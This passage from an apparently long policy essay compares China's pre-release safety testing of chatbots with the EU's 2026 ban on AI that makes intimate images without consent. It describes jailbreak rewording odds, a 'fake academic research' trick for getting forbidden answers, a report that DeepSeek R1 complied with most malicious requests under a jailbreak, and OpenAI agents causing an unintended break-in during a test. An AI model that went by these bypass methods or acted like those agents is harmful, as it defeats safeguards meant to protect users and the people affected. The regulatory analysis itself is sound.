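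The main weakness is that each pass mark applies to the whole sample. The bank needs only 20 questions out of 2,000 on endangering physical or mental health, the category that would cover instructions for self-harm. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about ten of them. A chatbot that gave harmful instructions in response to all ten but made no other mistakes would score 99 per cent. Separate pass marks for each risk would prevent this, but the company would have to ask many more questions about each one.

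Most of the standard covers what the company does. For example, the company must sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5 per cent "illegal and unhealthy" content. It must also check what users type and employ enough people to monitor the service. China therefore combines behavioural rules with many prescriptive and process duties.

### The test and the filing

Article 17 of the Measures requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a safety assessment and file with the regulator. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, found that this generally covers all chatbots and image generators open to the public.

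The company tests its own model, or pays someone else to, and sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China with its question banks and list of blocked keywords. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative and the managers in charge of the safety and legal assessments sign the report. A company that misses a requirement may still continue its application if it shows that a different measure achieves the same effect or explains how it plans to comply later.

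Officials also receive test accounts and put their own unpublished questions to the model before launch. Without these tests, the evidence would be poor because companies would be assessing their own models. If officials are dissatisfied, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

Scholars disagree about what to call this. Angela Huyue Zhang describes a system in which many firms merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan thinks officials have treated it more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until the model satisfies them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. The regulator publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

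Officials often ask for more than the documents require. Bit Wise cites advice from NetEase, which sells compliance services, to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general questions and aim for a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. According to sources in a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

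These demands have not kept general-purpose models off the market. Companies had filed 190 models by August 2024. By the end of October 2026 the total was 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model already on file. So a burden of proof before release need not amount to the ban that critics of red lines fear, but the burden here is light, because a company has to show only that nine answers in ten are acceptable, not that the model never crosses a line.

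The pace also raises doubts about how closely officials check each model. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the filing, more than two a day. Unless the regulator and its contractors have a great many testers, most models probably get a fairly short examination.

### What a pass proves

Suppose a model gives no unacceptable answers to 1,000 random questions. By the formula used earlier for red lines, its true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, or up to about 3,000 failures per million similar prompts. A model that only just passes could fail much more often.

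| Test result | Failures per million at the observed rate | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| No unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions | 0 | 0.3 per cent |
| 15 answers to 300 questions the model should refuse | 50,000 | 7.6 per cent |
| 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions | 100,000 | 11.7 per cent |

The hypothetical self-harm standard at the start of this discussion allowed five failures in 5,000 requests, or 0.1 per cent. China's general test allows a failure rate of 10 per cent, which is a hundred times higher.

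A model that should narrowly fail can also pass by luck. If it answers 6 per cent of a bank of 5,000 questions it should refuse, it has roughly a one in four chance of passing on a sample of 300. TC260-003 does not limit how many samples a company may draw, and with three attempts the chance of at least one pass rises to about 60 per cent. The regulator's own tests make drawing repeated samples less useful.

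The test questions are sampled at random, but only from a bank that the company wrote, and its staff may have left out questions that a lonely teenager or a determined activist would ask.

Some users will also look for failures deliberately. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, a user would have about an even chance of success after 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from each refusal and share the wordings that work. To limit such searching, TC260-003 required measures such as suspending users who enter illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the same 5 per cent assumption, five attempts would give a user about a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The 2025 standard keeps the idea but lets each company set the number.

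Suspension works only if the filter detects what the user is doing. Bit Wise gives the example of a user who asks about the Tiananmen Square protests, is refused, and then requests examples of foreign "misinformation" about them for academic research. A model could score well on the question banks and still supply those examples, because the tests don't include deliberate attempts to trick it. Bit Wise adds that Chinese chatbots on the market resisted such simple tricks, and that a separate security standard covers attacks on models.

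Training on the test questions weakens the inference even more. The 2025 standard suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. It does not require new questions for the second test. Suppose a model fails 200 questions out of 2,000, and the developer trains it on good answers to those 200. It might then answer all 2,000 acceptably but fail 6 per cent of questions it has never seen. A clean result on 1,000 questions from the old bank would not show whether the model meets the 0.3 per cent limit, because the developer has already removed the failures that the sample was supposed to find.

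A Chinese developer can get a misleading score by following the standard's advice in good faith, unlike Volkswagen, which had to hide its software from regulators. Stu Woo of the Wall Street Journal also reported that specialised agencies had sprung up to help AI companies pass the test. The best protection against misleading scores is the set of questions that officials keep secret, provided they change the questions often enough.

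### How Chinese models behave

On political subjects, Chinese models largely behave as the rules intend. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions Far More* (2026) describes how Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 sensitive questions to four Chinese and five Western models. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse or to answer inaccurately (Desmarais, *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, 2026). For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers questioned three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. All three followed the government's line on its political system and territorial claims.

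This is not evidence that the models break the 5 per cent limit on refusing permitted questions, because the questions were sensitive and Chinese officials would presumably want models to refuse many of them. Measuring over-refusal as the standard defines it would require a bank of questions that the authorities consider acceptable.

Inaccurate answers are arguably worse for users than refusals, because a user can see a refusal and look elsewhere. The test may even reward inaccurate answers. The standard defines accuracy partly by agreement with "mainstream perception", so an official version of events could count as a good answer.

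It is also hard to say how much of this behaviour comes from the test. Models learn from a censored Chinese internet, so they would probably pick up some of the official line anyway. No Chinese pass mark applies to American models, but Fortune (2026) reports that two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. It also cites Meta's Oversight Board, which found American models more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech.

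Some of the control over a chatbot's answers lies outside the model. ChinaTalk's earlier comparison, *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, found that models from Alibaba and Baichuan gave different answers on their Chinese platforms than on Hugging Face, while DeepSeek's answers were more consistent. A regulator that tests only the finished service cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal, and anyone who downloads the model gets it without the company's filter. The 2025 standard addresses this by applying the 90 per cent mark to the model's raw output.

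Chinese authorities still have to police AI-generated content after models have been tested and launched. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that they removed nearly a million pieces of it in three months, but that some officials were reluctant to regulate too much for fear of holding the industry back.

The list barely covers the dangers that most worry Russell and the drafters of the EU's Code. Under TC260-003, companies were to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 standard omits the passage. A request for malware could still come under "other content prohibited by laws", but companies need not include any test questions about it.

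A model can therefore pass and still be dangerous in these areas. In autumn 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American models it used for comparison complied with 8 per cent. The centre is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. But one would expect such a result when a company must prove its model safe on politics and discrimination and has no comparable test to pass on weapons or hacking.

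### Companions that imitate people

China has since written rules for human-like interactive services, where behaviour matters more than information. These are chatbots that imitate a person, for example as a friend or romantic partner. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, describes a system that began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and was largely complete with the 2026 measures on these services. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the measures, which took effect on 15 July.

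The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 combined behavioural rules with process duties, though the final measures may differ in detail. The behavioural rules included bans on encouraging suicide or self-harm and on manipulating users emotionally. A service also had to make clear that users were talking to an AI and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. The process duties included a safety assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The company also had to have staff ready to take over a conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide.

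An inspector can easily check whether a chatbot gives the two-hour reminder and admits to being an AI. Emotional manipulation is much harder to score. When a companion chatbot tells a user it missed them, the reply may be meant to comfort them or to keep them subscribed, and an inspector can seldom tell which from one reply. The inspector would need whole conversations, and perhaps the company's records of what it trained the model to achieve.

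Human-like companion services go through the filing system too. The Cyberspace Administration of China lists one among the 133 services that completed the process in September and October 2026. If ByteDance and Alibaba were typical, the rules' first effect was to remove some products rather than improve them. Removing them protects users from manipulation, but it is also a form of over-refusal that no bank of permitted questions would detect.

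### Which behaviours suit a pass mark

China has shown that a government can write behavioural rules for general-purpose models. Officials wrote the rules, companies prepared tests, and more than a thousand services went through the process.

The method works best when an examiner can recognise a failure from the answer alone, when failures are common enough to appear in a few thousand questions, and when society can tolerate the failures that remain. Racial insults and claims to be human meet these conditions fairly well. Help with a biological weapon does not, because even one useful answer to the wrong person might be intolerable. Question banks do not suit agents either. OpenAI's agents did their damage through thousands of small actions over three days, and no single answer would have revealed it.

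Vague categories also weaken the method, because two examiners may well disagree about whether an answer "harms the national image". If they disagree about 5 per cent of answers, the same model could fail with 88 per cent under one examiner and pass with 93 per cent under the other. Chinese companies can protect themselves by being cautious about anything political. In a country that protects free speech, a rule that encouraged such caution would be open to serious objection.

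A democratic legislature could adapt this method to questions about self-harm by defining the forbidden instructions narrowly and giving them their own pass mark. An independent body would write the questions, keep them secret and replace them after each test. If a chatbot gave no forbidden instructions in reply to 3,000 of them, its failure rate on such questions would probably be below one in 1,000. The body would also ask a few hundred legitimate questions, such as a nurse's query about overdose thresholds, and fail any chatbot that refused too many. Determined users would still find ways round the safeguards, so the legislature would need to require monitoring and correction after launch, as China's Measures do.

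## The EU ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent

In 2026 the EU also restricted what AI may produce, amending the AI Act to ban systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent or sexual abuse images of children. Process obligations already covered much of what went wrong, but lawmakers acted after Grok, xAI's chatbot, had altered photographs on a huge scale to make people appear undressed.

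### Nine days of Grok

Grok, which is part of the social network X, gained the ability to edit users' pictures in late December 2025. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini. The results appeared on X, and the company did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

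Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or over two a second, according to The Decoder, which cites the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Eunews reports the campaign group's broader estimate of 3 million sexualised images, and about 20,000 of child sexual abuse. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 for the images of children. All these figures are estimates, and "sexualised" covers more than nude images.

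The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the investigation mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before doing so. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle wrote that the outcome was still to come.

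### Duties that already applied

Under the Digital Services Act, every platform must remove illegal content it knows about. Child sexual abuse material is illegal throughout the EU, and intimate images made without consent are illegal in many member states. The largest platforms must also assess the risk of gender-based violence, and reassess it before launching important new features (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). X therefore had to consider how people would use a picture editor before releasing one.

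X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and judged the company's controls sufficient. She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. If she is right, X broke the law by leaving out a required step, and anyone who read the reports could have noticed. The process was weak because X decided what its assessment covered and nobody made it correct the omission in time.

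The Digital Services Act also has a gap, because it applies only when someone shares an image on an online platform. It does little about a person who makes an image with a separate app and shows it to classmates on a phone.

xAI had duties of its own under the AI Act. It had signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code, which mentions both kinds of image as examples of risks to consider, though not among the four that every signatory must assess. But nobody could have fined xAI for neglecting them in January, because the AI Office began enforcement only in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

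The AI Office would have had a difficult case even with its later powers, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. "Undressing" tools had been spreading since 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Grok made an existing capability easier to access.

### How the ban came about

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, and the proposal did not mention intimate images. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament that existing laws, above all the Digital Services Act, were enough (Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*). The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament each added a ban in March 2026 (the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

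Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the Parliament, said there was a perceived "lacuna in the law", according to Euronews.

Both arguments have some force. A platform's duty to remove an image begins after someone has made it, and by then other people may have copied it. By December, Virkkunen agreed that removing images after the harm, or being open about how they were made, was not enough, according to a statement quoted in Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026). But X had apparently not assessed Grok at all, so the case does not show that a proper assessment would have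 failed. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of the old ones.

The same law postponed many of the AI Act's process duties. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will start in December 2027 or August 2028. The ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

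### Purpose or missing safeguards

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) adds two bans to Article 5, the AI Act's list of forbidden practices. The first covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Article 5 forbids placing either kind of system on the market, putting it into service or using it.

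If the entries stood alone, one forbidden image might be enough for a breach. But a new paragraph restricts them, so that a provider breaks the ban only if its system fails one of two tests:

- The purpose test: the provider intends the system to make such material.
- The safeguards test: the system can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

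In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, McNamara called the result an "outright ban" on undressing apps. He is right about those apps, but for every other system the law requires safeguards rather than banning the image itself. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* cites Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority, who has also stressed that the rules do not prohibit the technology itself.

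The ban also applies to deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, but only if they use it for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Most people who typed requests to Grok were presumably private users, so the ban would not have applied to them, though criminal law might have, depending on the country. From 2027 an EU directive will require every member state to criminalise making such images and then publishing them.

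The definition of an intimate image is narrow too. It covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, for example, but not partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. An AI system can therefore still put a stranger in an ordinary bikini without breaching the ban, even though a bikini picture set off the events on X. The estimates of 1.8 or 3 million images therefore don't measure how many images the ban would have stopped.

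### How a process standard comes back

The safeguards test is an obligation of means, requiring adequate measures to prevent the banned material but not requiring that they always succeed. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways to get around them. The preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, detecting abuse, and letting people report it.

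The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than the preamble's wording about sufficiently reducing its likelihood. Providers would be unwise to rely on the softer wording, because the article is binding and the preamble only helps courts interpret it. Under either wording, a provider accused of a breach will want test results, records of complaints and evidence of how quickly it fixed each fault. A process obligation would have required it to produce much the same documents.

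Testing is legally difficult for child sexual abuse material, because producing the material can be a crime. The preamble treats compliance tests as legitimate where national law provides a defence for people who act with proper authority. A provider in a country without a clear defence would take a legal risk by gathering the evidence it needs.

The ban still differs from the Code in important ways. The legislature has named the harm, so a provider cannot set its own risk tier and declare the result acceptable. The provider's safeguards must match the state of the art, regardless of what it commits to in its own framework. A provider whose system never makes the images complies even if it has no paperwork. But if a user defeats reasonable safeguards and someone is hurt, the provider has broken no rule.

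The penalties are also higher, with a maximum of €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €1.4 billion, compared with €600 million for breaching its duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

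National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, but only the AI Office supervises systems built into the largest platforms. For those systems, the preamble makes the platform's risk assessments, safeguards and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry". An official concerned about Grok would therefore start with the same kind of report that had omitted Grok. The AI Office can still open its own investigation, but officials need the company's consent to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other.

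On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also relied on process duties under the Digital Services Act. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had assessed the risks from undressing apps and what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading.

### The ban applied to three systems

An app that advertises its ability to undress anyone in a photograph fails the purpose test as soon as it goes on the EU market. The regulator can establish this from the advertisement alone, without measuring how often the app works. If the company relabels it as a swimwear fitting tool, the safeguards test still applies, and an app that readily undresses strangers would fail it. A service for consenting adults can remain legal, but under the preamble it should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, and a box ticked by whoever uploads the photograph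 is unlikely to be enough.

The main difficulty is reaching the people behind such apps. Entrevue points out that some platforms operate from outside the EU. The Commission is therefore interested in app stores and search engines, which have offices in Europe and can remove an app or a link within hours.

A general image generator with imperfect filters is a harder case. Suppose testers try 1,000 different wordings to get one to undress people, and ten work. If the same ten work again the next day, the outcome is reproducible. The regulator would then compare the filters with the state of the art. If similar generators comply only once in 1,000 attempts, the comparison would count against the provider. A wording that still works a month after a complaint would also count heavily against it, because the provider has to correct faults that people report.

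Even the better filter would fail to protect some people. If users made 100,000 attempts a day and one in 1,000 succeeded, the generator would produce 100 forbidden images a day, and its provider might still comply with the ban. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, would be a good place to state what failure rate is tolerable.

Grok would probably have failed the safeguards test in January, at least for the images that showed intimate parts. Simple requests kept working for days. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which would make it hard to argue that the safeguards were reasonable for a service with tens of millions of users.

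The third system is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Whether its provider is responsible depends on the phrase "significant technical modification". If a user can turn off the filter by deleting a line of code, the change is hardly significant, and the original provider should have foreseen it. If a user has to collect thousands of pictures and retrain the model, the provider is probably not responsible. Small add-on files, which one person trains and thousands of others install in minutes, fall between these cases. The text leaves unclear whether the skill needed to make such a file or the ease of installing it determines if the modification is significant.

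A provider that publishes only a model's parameters could also argue that the new ban does not apply to it, because the ban covers AI systems and the AI Act treats a model as a component, which becomes a system once someone adds parts such as a user interface. However, the legislators evidently did not mean to exempt all open-source releases, since the preamble discusses them when it describes how providers should correct misuse. The preamble calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, because a provider cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

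The user who altered the model may be easier to deal with. If he offers it to the public as an undressing service, he becomes the provider of a system with a forbidden purpose. But if he uses it alone at home, he is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. The 2027 directive may not apply to the pictures he makes of adults either, unless he makes them accessible to the public.

### Why legislators could agree on this rule

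The forbidden material is fairly easy to recognise. Legislators could list the body parts concerned and exclude cartoons, and an examiner can apply that definition to most pictures without special training. Consent is harder to establish from the picture, because the same image is lawful if the person agreed to it. The researcher Silvia Semenzin, whom Attack of the Fanboy also cites, thinks that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent. The developer of a general image generator can avoid the question by making it refuse all requests to undress people.

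It can do so because users lose very little when a system refuses. The preamble mentions medical simulations and virtual fitting rooms, but a hospital can use a specialised tool and a virtual fitting room can show customers wearing underwear.

There was also broad political agreement that such images are wrong, though the votes overstate it slightly because they covered the whole Omnibus, including the delays for industry. Eunews reports that two parliamentary committees supported the Parliament's version by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament then passed the Omnibus by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). This agreement cannot explain the timing either, since people had been downloading the apps for years.

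The visibility of the victims explains the timing better. The images appeared on a public network and showed real people's faces, and the Parliament announced within weeks that it would seek a ban. Some legislators had personal experience of the problem. Entrevue describes a study by the think tank Agora Digital Transformation that linked fifty European parliamentarians to deepfake pornography. Adding the ban to the Omnibus, which was already going through the Parliament, was also faster than passing a separate law.

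Providers also knew how to prevent such images. Nudity filters are an established technology, so the legislators could refer to a state of the art. The table compares generating these images with two of the dangers that concern Russell and the drafters of the Code.

| Condition | Intimate images without consent | Help with biological weapons | Unauthorised intrusion by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
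| An examiner can recognise a failure. | Usually, except for consent. | Only with expertise, because the same answer may help vaccine research. | Usually, from the victim's records, except for the owner's permission. |
| Refusing costs little legitimate use. | Yes. | For a few narrow requests, but not for biology in general. | No. Security testers need the same skills. |
| The public agrees that the act is wrong. | Yes. | Yes. | Yes. |
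| There are visible victims. | A very large number. | None on a comparable scale. | A few, such as Hugging Face. |
| Society can tolerate some failures. | The law does, at a cost to the victims. | No. | Sometimes, but not at a hospital. |

A ban on help with biological weapons could copy the wording for intimate images, but the purpose test would cover almost no providers, because no company sells a chatbot for making weapons. The safeguards test would go further than the Code, since providers could no longer decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable. But "reasonable" safeguards are a weak standard when one failure could kill thousands of people. The legislature would need a stricter test for a short list of requests, such as instructions for making a named pathogen more contagious. It acted on intimate images only after there were visible victims, and with biological weapons that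 would be too late.

Unauthorised intrusion is a closer match because it also depends on whether someone consented, in this case the server's owner. But agents are sold partly for their computer skills, so a provider cannot simply make them refuse anything that resembles hacking.

A similar ban modelled on the new one would also not have covered most of what happened in July. The new ban applies to systems on the market and to deployers who intend the forbidden result, but OpenAI was running a test, partly with an unreleased model, and says it did not intend the break-in. Even a ban that covered tests would have to define adequate containment.
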